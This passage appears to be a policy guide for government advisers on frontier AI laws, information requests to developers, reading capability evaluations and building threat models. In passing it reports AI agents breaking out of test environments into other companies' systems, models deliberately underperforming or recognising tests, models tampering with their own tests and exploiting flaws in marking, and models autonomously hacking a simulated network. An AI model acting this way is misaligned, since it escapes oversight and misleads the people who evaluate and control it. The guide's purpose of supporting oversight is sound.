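New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and its final amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it copies California's thresholds and much of its wording, and also requires large, privately held developers to declare who owns 5% or more of them. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write rules requiring more. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, the first fine would be less than 0.2% of that revenue, so bad publicity is probably the greater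 deterrent. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes a similar law in Illinois, which also requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring.

The EU's duties can begin earlier, before a model's training ends. Under the AI Act, a company that plans to sell a model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its training will exceed 10^25 operations. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Those that sign the code's safety chapter give the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and, normally by the time of release, a report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did in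 2025, but it must then show that it complies by other means. The AI Office can also demand information, as it did from OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026.

Experts disagree about how much California's SB 53 achieves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a way of producing evidence by having companies disclose what they do and public bodies check their claims. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the state has no systematic way of checking, so enforcement will depend on news stories, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The objection seems right about the current law. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies in September 2026 to recommend how to require independent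 verification, which suggests he accepts part of the objection.

### Incident reports

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. In New York, the limit will be 72 hours. Both states require developers to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code sets limits of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The reports can be brief. New York's form will include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher.

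The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. In summer 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems, but SB 53 did not cover the case involving OpenAI (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York's shorter deadline would probably have made no difference, because the state defines an incident in nearly the same way.

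Kolt and colleagues want developers to report near misses as well as actual harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* presents the industry's case for keeping most near-miss reporting voluntary. The Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that a broad duty to report would make serious incidents hard to find among trivial ones. This is a real danger for an office with few staff. But members of the Forum's voluntary scheme have so far shared information only with each other, so governments would learn little from it. A sensible compromise would be to require reports of a few kinds of near miss, such as a model reaching an outside system without permission. Newsom has asked for recommendations on covering loss-of-control incidents of this kind. OpenAI also wants a stronger law, including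 a requirement to monitor models during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

### Employees and whistleblowers

An adviser can learn more from talking to the engineer who ran a test than from reading the report on it. The adviser should ask for that person by role, since otherwise the company will probably send someone from its policy team. Good questions include what the engineer would have tested with another month, which result was most surprising, and what the written report left out. Asking a second employee the same questions shows whether the first answer was one person's opinion. Companies can refuse interviews, and staff may be cautious if a company lawyer is listening.

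The September accord may make such conversations easier. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to place outside experts inside their development process, with the power to blow the whistle if something goes wrong. The experts' independence will depend largely on who chooses and pays them.

Whistleblowers are the only source in this section that a developer can't simply cut off. Ordinary legal protection mostly covers people who report illegal acts, but many AI risks don't involve breaking the law, as current and former employees of frontier companies complained in an open letter that CSET quotes. SB 53 also protects staff who report catastrophic risks, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents. CSET proposes a secure line for employees to tell a federal body such as CAISI when their company breaks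 its own commitments or threatens national security, possibly with payments to compensate them for damage to their careers.

A tip shows only what one person saw, and that person may have a grievance. The adviser should use it to decide what to ask the company, and include the question in a longer request so that the request does not identify the source.

| Channel | What it delivers | How fast | Can the developer decline? |
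|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and AISI agreements | Hands-on testing, sometimes of unreleased models | Before release, if the company submits the model in time | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | Access to models with strong hacking skills | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Yes |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from January 2027 | Public safety frameworks and release reports; confidential summaries of internal risks | At release, and about every three months | No |
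| EU AI Act and code of practice | Early notification, model reports and answers to the AI Office | From two weeks after the company knows a model will qualify | It can decline the code but not the Act |
| Incident reports | A short account of a serious event | 72 hours to 15 days in the two states; 2 to 15 days in the EU | No, but the definitions leave out many events |
| Interviews | Explanations, doubts and unwritten knowledge | Days or weeks | Yes |
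| Whistleblowers | Facts the company left out | Unpredictable | No |

### Models that companies never submit

Most of these channels depend on a developer releasing a model. Under Executive Order 14409, government access comes before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, so a model that the developer keeps to itself may never reach the government. The order lets developers ask whether a model "under development" qualifies, but it is unclear whether officials would test it at that stage. In California, the duty to publish a report begins when a third party gets the model.

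The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, calls this the undisclosed-models loophole. Its paper *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, internal models could handle tasks about 20% to 40% longer. The gap can be larger than average if capabilities jump suddenly or a model stays internal for longer. For example, OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later.

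The quarterly summaries that developers send to California, and will soon send to New York, partly close the gap. But the developers are summarizing their own assessments, and only large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, have to report. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, so it probably falls below that threshold however capable its systems are.

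The America First Policy Institute offers three options. The administration could extend the voluntary framework to any model that matches or beats the company's best on the classified benchmark, whatever its stage of development. It could make access to those models compulsory. Or it could have companies report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their best internal models, including their test scores and the compute spent on running them. Companies would struggle to evade the trigger in the first two options by renaming a model or claiming that it is unfinished. But a model in training changes constantly and might pass the trigger many times, and the benchmark would still miss dangers other than hacking. Regular reports look like the best place to start because they take little work and officials could use them to decide which models to ask to test.

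### Developers' objections

Developers have good reasons to protect some **trade secrets**. A training schedule can show rivals when a developer will release its next model, and the amount of compute used reveals much of the cost. Kolt and colleagues suggest tiered access. Only governments would see training methods and future plans. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to vetted experts and to developers that contribute information themselves. The tiers overlap because a new safety technique may also be commercially valuable. Advisers can avoid some of the difficulty by asking for less. To assess biological risks, for example, they need to know whether the training data includes biological sequences, but they can leave out questions about books and websites, which may raise copyright issues.

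The risk of **leaks** is the most serious objection. A file describing how a company protects its model weights would be very useful to a thief, and a ministry may be easier to break into than the company. Belfield suggests that a company could say publicly that its security is adequate, and tell only its government which level it meets on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. SB 53 limits access to internal-use reports to officials with a specific need to know, and exempts the reports from public-records requests. If a ministry can't store such material securely, its officials should read it at the company's office and take no copy. Some supposed secrets are already visible. For example, Belfield points out that satellite images can often show the power supply of a very large data centre.

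Belfield argues that reporting would burden companies little, because they already have all the information on the pre-training list and writing it up costs a tiny fraction of what a training run does. This is convincing for a single request, but less so when several American states, the EU and other governments each want the information in a different format. California and New York can both accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, if there is one. Until then, advisers should accept documents that a company has already written for someone else.

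Companies worry about **delay** because a rival may release first. Governments can shorten delays by learning the training dates early and having testers ready when the model is finished. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that tight deadlines for incident reports make the reports unreliable, because finding the cause takes time. Both state laws largely address this problem by letting a company file a short report first and amend it later.

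The Forum adds that companies will say less if sharing information voluntarily exposes them to penalties. An adviser can promise to use an answer only for the briefing, but should first check that the law allows such a promise.

### A sample information request

This request is for the release decision in the earlier example. The company has just announced that it will release a model in six weeks, on 8 March, and the minister must decide by 1 March whether to ask for a delay.

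Suppose a minister has five weeks to decide whether to ask a company to postpone a new model, offer it first to vetted customers, or release it as planned. The minister's advisers can request only information that could affect that choice. Within a week, they can ask for the date the first outside customer or partner will get the model, and for the compute used to train it, including the number and type of chips and the training dates. They can also ask whether staff use any other model, released or not, that beats this one on the company's tests of hacking, biology or AI research, and what each such model can access. This includes models that produce training data, test other models or run the company's infrastructure. Within two weeks, they can ask for all hacking and biology test results, including unpublished ones, with the tools and computing time the model was given; the names of outside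 testers, the version each received and the number of days each had; incidents and near misses from the past seven months involving the model or its test versions, including any unauthorised access to another system; and any step in the company's safety framework that it has skipped, changed or not finished. They can also request an hour with the engineer who led the hacking tests, and two weeks' access for a testing institute to the model with and without its safeguards. The advisers can accept existing documents, ask the company to mark trade secrets, and limit readership to four named officials with security clearance, who can read the answers about compute and other models at the company's office without taking copies. If the company cannot answer a question, they can ask whether the reason is legal, commercial, a matter of security, or that nobody has measured it, and tell the company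 that the minister will hear which items it declined and why.

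## How to read capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a defined set of tasks under stated conditions. Advisers usually see the result as a single number, but the same model can score very differently under different conditions. An adviser who obtains a company's results still has to find out which version of the model the testers used, how much help they gave it, whom they compared it with, and how much the score would change if they repeated the test.

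### A recent result and its conditions

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network for people or models to attack). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

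Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. The network had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders. AISI had turned off one of Windows's defences because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But AISI thinks better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

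Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a careful reading of the result that a minister can act on. Haigh called it a significant step up, but not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. Haigh also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

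A claim that a model succeeded in "every completed run" is hard to interpret without the number of runs. If a model succeeds in all of five runs, its true success rate could be as low as 55%, because a model with that rate would succeed five times in a row about one time in twenty. For ten successes in ten runs, the equivalent lower bound is 74%. An adviser should ask how many runs there were and how many unfinished runs the testers excluded.

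### What kind of test it was

AISI uses several kinds of test, including cyber ranges, and they support different conclusions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, lists the main ones.

| Kind of test | What happens | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model answers questions, and software marks them | Whether the model can do the work as well as answer questions about it |
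| Long-form task | The model writes something longer, such as a laboratory protocol | Whether a person could follow it |
| Agent task | The model uses software tools to finish a job, such as attacking a range | Whether it would succeed against people who respond |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists try to defeat the model's safeguards | How many other people have the skill to do the same |
| Uplift study | People attempt a task with and without the model | Whether the volunteers resemble the people who worry the government |

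A test's name isn't enough to identify it, because companies sometimes alter published tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ProtocolQA, a biology test that OpenAI changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions before using it on its o3 model. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but it also meant that the score couldn't usefully be compared with results on the original. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing will score about 25% by guessing.

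It also matters whether a result compares odds or success rates. AISI found that when people without a scientific background used frontier models, their odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times those of people who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.25, and multiplying that by 4.7 gives a success rate of 54% for the group using models. That is a large effect, but it makes success 2.7 times as likely, not 4.7 times. AISI's confidence interval, from 2.8 to 7.9, would put the models group's success rate between 41% and 66%. Writing a feasible protocol is also only one of the steps towards causing harm.

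### Which version, and how hard the testers tried

Developers keep changing a model while testers work on it. In spring 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and then received a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of the cyber ranges AISI had at the time. It solved the easier one, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts and the harder one, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. A briefing based on the earlier checkpoint would have understated what Mythos Preview could do.

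OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's model solved it in 6. Two equally good models would differ by three or more successes in ten roughly a quarter of the time, so it would be a mistake to tell a minister that Anthropic's model was twice as good at hacking.

Elicitation is the effort, tools and computing time that testers use to get a model's best performance on a test. This includes the scaffold, the software around the model that lets it use tools and break a job into steps. According to AISI, the best scaffolds in late 2024 had an average success rate on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, almost 40% higher than that of the best model with a basic scaffold. An outsider who improves the scaffold after a model's release can therefore get better performance than its developer measured.

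Testers also set a budget, usually counted in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview up to 50 million tokens for each of its hardest hacking exercises, and the model succeeded in 73% of the expert-level ones. No model could complete any of those before April 2025. AISI set a limit of 2.5 million tokens for easier exercises, so an adviser who put both sets of results on one chart would be comparing budgets as well as models.

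A model's score can depend heavily on the test setup, as results on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 show. In this test, a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, but on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The ARC Prize organisation, which runs the test, verified the perfect score, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). An adviser who compares only each model's highest score would therefore rank OpenAI's model first, even though Anthropic's scored higher under the same conditions.

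Scores from the standard setup are useful for ranking models. Most questions about danger, however, are about what a determined user could achieve. To answer those, advisers should use the best result anybody has obtained and assume that it will rise.

### Whom the testers compared it with

Whether a model is "better than experts" depends on the experts and the questions. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions and gave them to people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 38%. By 2025 the best models beat that baseline by up to 60%. This is a relative increase, which puts the top score at about 61%, so the models were still getting about two questions in five wrong. The result also doesn't show that a model could replace a biologist, whose job mostly consists of things other than answering questions.

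A low human score can also mean that the questions were outside the experts' specialities, or that the experts had too little time or no reason to try. Advisers should ask how the testers recruited people, whether they paid them for good answers, and whether the humans could use the same tools as the model. If the model searched the web and the humans worked from memory, the comparison mostly measures the effect of web access.

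### How a time horizon is computed

Percentages on different tests are hard to compare, and they don't say how much work a model can take on. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, therefore measures models by the length of the tasks they can finish. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it completes with a stated reliability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out how it works in practice:

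1. METR collects self-contained tasks that software can mark, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For two people who took one hour and four hours, that mean is two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
3. It runs the model on every task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got the points by exploiting a flaw in the marking.
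4. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is a logistic one, fitted to the logarithm of task length. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, METR reported a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). Those two points imply that k is about 1.37, which gives the rest of the curve.

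| Time a human expert takes | Predicted chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96% |
| 20 minutes | 80% |
| 55 minutes | 50% |
| 110 minutes | 28% |
| 4 hours | 12% |
| 8 hours | 5% |

The same model has a horizon of nearly an hour or of 20 minutes, depending on the reliability required. At 99% reliability, the curve would give about two minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The difference in reliability helps explain why Bengio and colleagues' half-hour figure from February 2026 is so far below METR's 12-hour estimate for the best model that month. METR's estimate is for tasks that the model completed only half the time.

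The reliability level to quote depends on how the AI will be used. A hospital that wants software to run unsupervised needs far more than 80% reliability, while a criminal who can retry after every failure may need only 50%, or much less.

AISI uses the same method on hacking tasks. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resembled those in its test. Most press reports give only the 16-minute figure, but advisers could copy AISI's format, which also includes the success rate, the token limit, the comparison with human experts and the kind of task.

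A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, expressed as the time they take human experts. It doesn't measure how long the model can work on its own, and models usually finish much faster than people. The 15.4 hours in the Zero Energy result is a running time, so it isn't comparable to a time horizon. At a model's 50% horizon, its success rate averages about 50% across tasks but can vary widely between them. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks a model is good at can therefore get a success rate well above 50%.

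### How uncertain the horizons are

Fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. If a model solves nearly all the long tasks, the results don't show where its success rate would start to fall, so they can't put a firm upper limit on the estimate. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used for that estimate.

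Timing people on long tasks is expensive, so data on how long people take is weakest for these tasks, where it matters most. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of them were eight hours or longer. It had timed people on only five of those, and the other 26 lengths were estimates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times. It found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time, the time it takes the horizon to double, changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that makes all the horizons too long by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, though, which could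 still distort the rate.

Equal steps on the chart may not represent equal gains in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI fairly well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between about 2 and 30 minutes. Doubling the time horizon from 5 minutes to 10 may therefore represent a different gain in ability from doubling it from 5 hours to 10.

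### How fast the horizon is growing

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and as of May, AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. For comparison, AISI calculated from METR's data that the horizon for software tasks was doubling every 4.2 months.

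The difference between these rates compounds over time. After n months, a horizon with a doubling time of d months has grown by a factor of 2^(n/d). Over two years, an 8-month doubling time gives three doublings, so a one-hour horizon grows to 8 hours. A 4.7-month doubling time gives about 5.1 doublings, so the same horizon grows to about 34 hours.

| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
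|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 hours | 2.8 hours | 8 hours |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 hours | 5.9 hours | 34 hours |
| 4.2 months | 2.7 hours | 7.2 hours | 52 hours |

The choice among these rates makes little difference to a decision about the next six months, but it matters more than almost anything else for a five-year plan to train cyber defenders, and no one should offer a single figure for such a plan. AISI says that its curve is neither a prediction nor a law. The 4.7-month figure is also based on a small number of models, although leaving out any one of them only moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

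Errors in the level of a time horizon matter less for planning than they seem to. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 2.3 shifts the projected date of a given capability by less than six months.

AISI's tests could not have measured much more growth. Its longest task took 12 hours, and only six lasted eight hours or more. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. It kept the limit so that it could compare models over time, and accepted that the results would understate what the models could do.

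METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated 20 November 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

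A model's absence from METR's chart is little evidence of how capable it is, because METR has limited staff, skips some releases and needs at least one to two weeks to test a model. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its published time horizons, so an adviser who quotes one should give its date.

### Why a low score is weak evidence

A success shows that a model can do a task, at least under the test conditions, but a failure shows only that these testers did not get it to succeed. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers of company reports often can't tell whether a model scored badly because it lacked the ability, because the testers elicited it poorly or because its safeguards made it refuse. Someone who later bypasses the safeguards will find out whether the model has the ability, possibly after it has gone on sale.

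Chance also affects test results. A model that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a success rate of 26%. If its true rate is 10%, it will fail all ten about a third of the time, yet an attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently, or deliberately do worse than they can.

A low score is more convincing evidence that a model lacks a capability when the testers tried hard to raise it. Advisers should look for tests run without safeguards, by people who knew the subject and had weeks to work on it, in which extra computing time had stopped improving the results. AISI's range tests often don't meet the last condition. On its earlier ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that performance would probably have kept improving with more. A low score is also more convincing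 if the model failed at the easier parts of the task. A model that completes 30 of the 32 steps in an attack has failed, but a slightly better model could complete all 32.

This asymmetry affects the release decision in the earlier example, where the test missed 20% of dangerous models. A hurried test might miss 60%, and a minister who heard only that the model had passed would not know which kind of test it had taken.

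### Why tests wear out

Tests can lose their value within months of publication. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored below 1%. By November the best models scored between 70% and 80% on the standard setup. A test is most informative when some models pass and others fail, and it can't distinguish them once they all score near 100%. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, so they differed only in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, more than twice as much as its successor's.

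Models may also have seen a test's answers during training. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that asks models to fix real faults in public software projects, and companies quoted their scores on it for years. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

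Memorised answers can inflate a model's score, while faulty problems can lower it. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the problems and scores 60% overall. It solved only half of the problems it had not seen, so the overall score overstates its ability. But if a tenth of the problems reject every correct answer, even a perfect programmer could score no more than 90%, and a model at 88% is already close to that limit. When scores level off, an adviser should ask whether the models have stopped improving or are near the highest score the test allows.

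The simplest protection against memorisation is to use unpublished tasks. METR keeps some of its tasks private, and it tests open-weight models only through services that keep no copy of the tasks. If the tasks are public, the adviser can ask when they were published, when the model's training data ends and whether the model could search the web during the test. A much lower score on newly written problems of the same difficulty is a strong sign of memorisation.

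Trends in scores can also mislead when an institute replaces an old test with a harder one, because scores fall even though no model has got worse. The institute needs to run a few older models on the new test so that readers can compare the two sets of scores.

### The gap between tests and use

The evaluation gap is the difference between how a model performs in tests and how it performs in real work. For time horizons, part of the gap comes from using tasks that can be marked automatically. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out, as METR itself had acknowledged, that the test tasks involve no other people or AI agents, rarely limit resources, and include few that punish a mistake. Witkin is right that the results don't transfer directly to real work. METR found that its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole of the work than when software checked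 it. But Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or become dangerous, because a model that couldn't do tidy tasks would be unlikely to manage messy ones.

Google and OpenAI have now published data on their own staff's use of AI, which Naam compares with METR's benchmark in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for impossible requests and broken tools. Naam estimates that METR's benchmark would give task lengths of roughly six and nine hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

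The comparison is less damning than the title suggests. Naam did not have METR measurements for these models and inferred them from a general capability score. The task times also differ because METR times people who are new to a task, as a freelance contractor would be, while the companies' tasks are done by specialists who know the code. Naam cites estimates that a specialist can be up to ten times faster, which alone would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four. The rest probably reflects vague instructions, unfamiliar systems and work that is hard to check. Even so, an adviser who relies on a benchmark to tell a finance minister that AI can now do a full day's work is likely to be wrong about most jobs.

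The gap may be smaller for hacking. An attacker immediately knows whether a break-in has worked, can try again and can choose the weakest of a thousand companies. Real networks sometimes have worse defences than AISI's simulated one, which is presumably why the NCSC was worried despite the caveats. But real networks also have staff who notice intruders, which Zero Energy did not. So an adviser should ask about the gap separately for each use, rather than discount every score by the same amount.

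### Questions for the evaluator

STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, lists 28 items that a company's report on a model should cover. They developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. They wrote it for chemical and biological question sets, but thought it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity and other fields. The questions below draw on STREAM and add others on memorised tasks and the gap between tests and use.

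| Question | What to look for in the answer |
|---|---|
| Which harm is this ability relevant to, and what score would have ruled the ability in or out? | A threshold that the testers wrote down before they saw the results |
| Can we see a sample task and the model's response? | A task that resembles the work the minister is worried about |
| How many tasks were there, and who or what marked them? | If a model did the marking, a check against human markers |
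| Did you alter a published test? | A list of the changes, and no comparison with scores on the original |
| Which exact version did you test? | The version that customers or staff will use, or a stronger one |
| Which safeguards were active? | Separate results with and without them |
| What tools, tokens and time did the model have? | Evidence on whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped |
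| How many times did you run each task, and which runs did you leave out? | A range as well as an average, and a reason for every exclusion |
| Who were the humans in the comparison? | Relevant experts with the same tools, enough time and a reason to try |
| Could the model have seen the tasks? | Private tasks, or ones newer than the training data |
| How did the test differ from real conditions? | Differences that made the task harder as well as ones that made it easier |
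| Did anyone on the team disagree with the conclusion? | Names or roles, so that the adviser can speak to them |
| How long did you have to study the results before release? | Weeks, not days |
| What do you expect the next model to score? | A figure that officials can check later |

An adviser with time for only a few of these questions should choose them according to the result. If the score is reassuring, the most useful questions are about safeguards, tools and the number of attempts, because the answers show whether the testers could have missed something. If the score is alarming, the adviser should first ask how the model compares with humans and how the test differed from real conditions.

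STREAM assesses how well a company has reported a test, so a thoroughly documented bad test could still satisfy every item. Some honest reports will also be incomplete, because publishing a sample task on pathogens might help someone cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company then give the details to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and publish that body's statement about them. A government adviser can also ask the institute whether it would have drawn the same conclusion as the company.

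## Judging risk from capabilities, safeguards and incidents

AISI's test showed that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a simulated company network. The danger to a real hospital also depends on whether anyone wants to attack it, whether they can get past the model's safeguards, whether the hospital's staff would notice the attack, and how fast the staff could restore their systems. A model with an alarming test score may add little risk if any one of these factors prevents serious harm, and a weaker model that anyone can use without safeguards may add more.

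### Building a threat model

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to a particular harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* borrows a division from national security work: threat (who acts and why), vulnerability (where systems can fail) and consequence (how much damage follows). For a frontier model, it helps to split these into five questions:

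1. Who would act, and how many such people are there?
2. What does the model add to what they could do without it?
3. Which safeguards stand in the way, and how often do they fail?
4. What obstacles remain after that, such as materials, money, practical skill and the police?
5. How large is the harm, and can anyone reverse it?

Advisers most often neglect the second question. A model whose explanation is no better than a textbook's adds almost nothing to the risk, however alarming its answer looks.

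These questions suit misuse, where a person uses a model to do harm. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against the wishes of its developer and users, and they can't stop it. To assess that risk, the adviser needs to know whether the model can do this, whether it tends to, and whether anyone would notice in time. Wider social effects, such as lost jobs, may involve neither an attacker nor a malfunction. Evidence about one kind of risk rarely transfers to another. For example, a company could block every terrorist who tried to misuse its models and still have models that tamper with their own tests.

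### A worked risk chain

Suppose an adviser wants to estimate the yearly chance that a group uses a certain model to cause a disaster. The numbers below are invented. The adviser's experts think each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Yearly risk if only this step changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group tries | 10% | 20% | 40% | 0.06% to 0.24% |
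| It gets past the safeguards | 10% | 30% | 90% | 0.04% to 0.36% |
| It completes the technical work with the model's help | 0.5% | 5% | 50% | 0.012% to 1.2% |
| Nobody stops it in time | 20% | 40% | 80% | 0.06% to 0.24% |

Multiplying the middle figures gives 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.12% a year. If the disaster would cause a loss of 10,000, in the units of the earlier release example, the expected loss is 12 a year.

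Multiplying all the low figures gives 0.001%, and multiplying all the high ones gives 14%. That range is too wide to use, but the experts are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction about every step. If their errors are unrelated, the 90% range for the product is roughly 0.008% to 1.8%.

Most of that uncertainty is about the technical step. Knowing exactly how likely a group was to try would hardly change the range (0.009% to 1.7%), while knowing exactly how likely it was to complete the technical step would narrow the range to between about 0.03% and 0.5%. The adviser should therefore spend the research budget on the technical step, even if the intelligence agencies can provide more information about who might try.

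Using the middle figures also understates the average risk, which a minister needs to compare expected losses. If the probability for the technical step is equally likely to be 0.5%, 5% or 50%, its average is 18.5%, and the yearly risk is 0.44% rather than 0.12%.

The model accounts for only part of this risk. If the group would have had a 2% chance of completing the work without it, the model adds only three percentage points at that step. The added risk is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.03 × 0.4, or about 0.07% a year. This assumes that the model doesn't lead more groups to try.

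### When multiplying misleads

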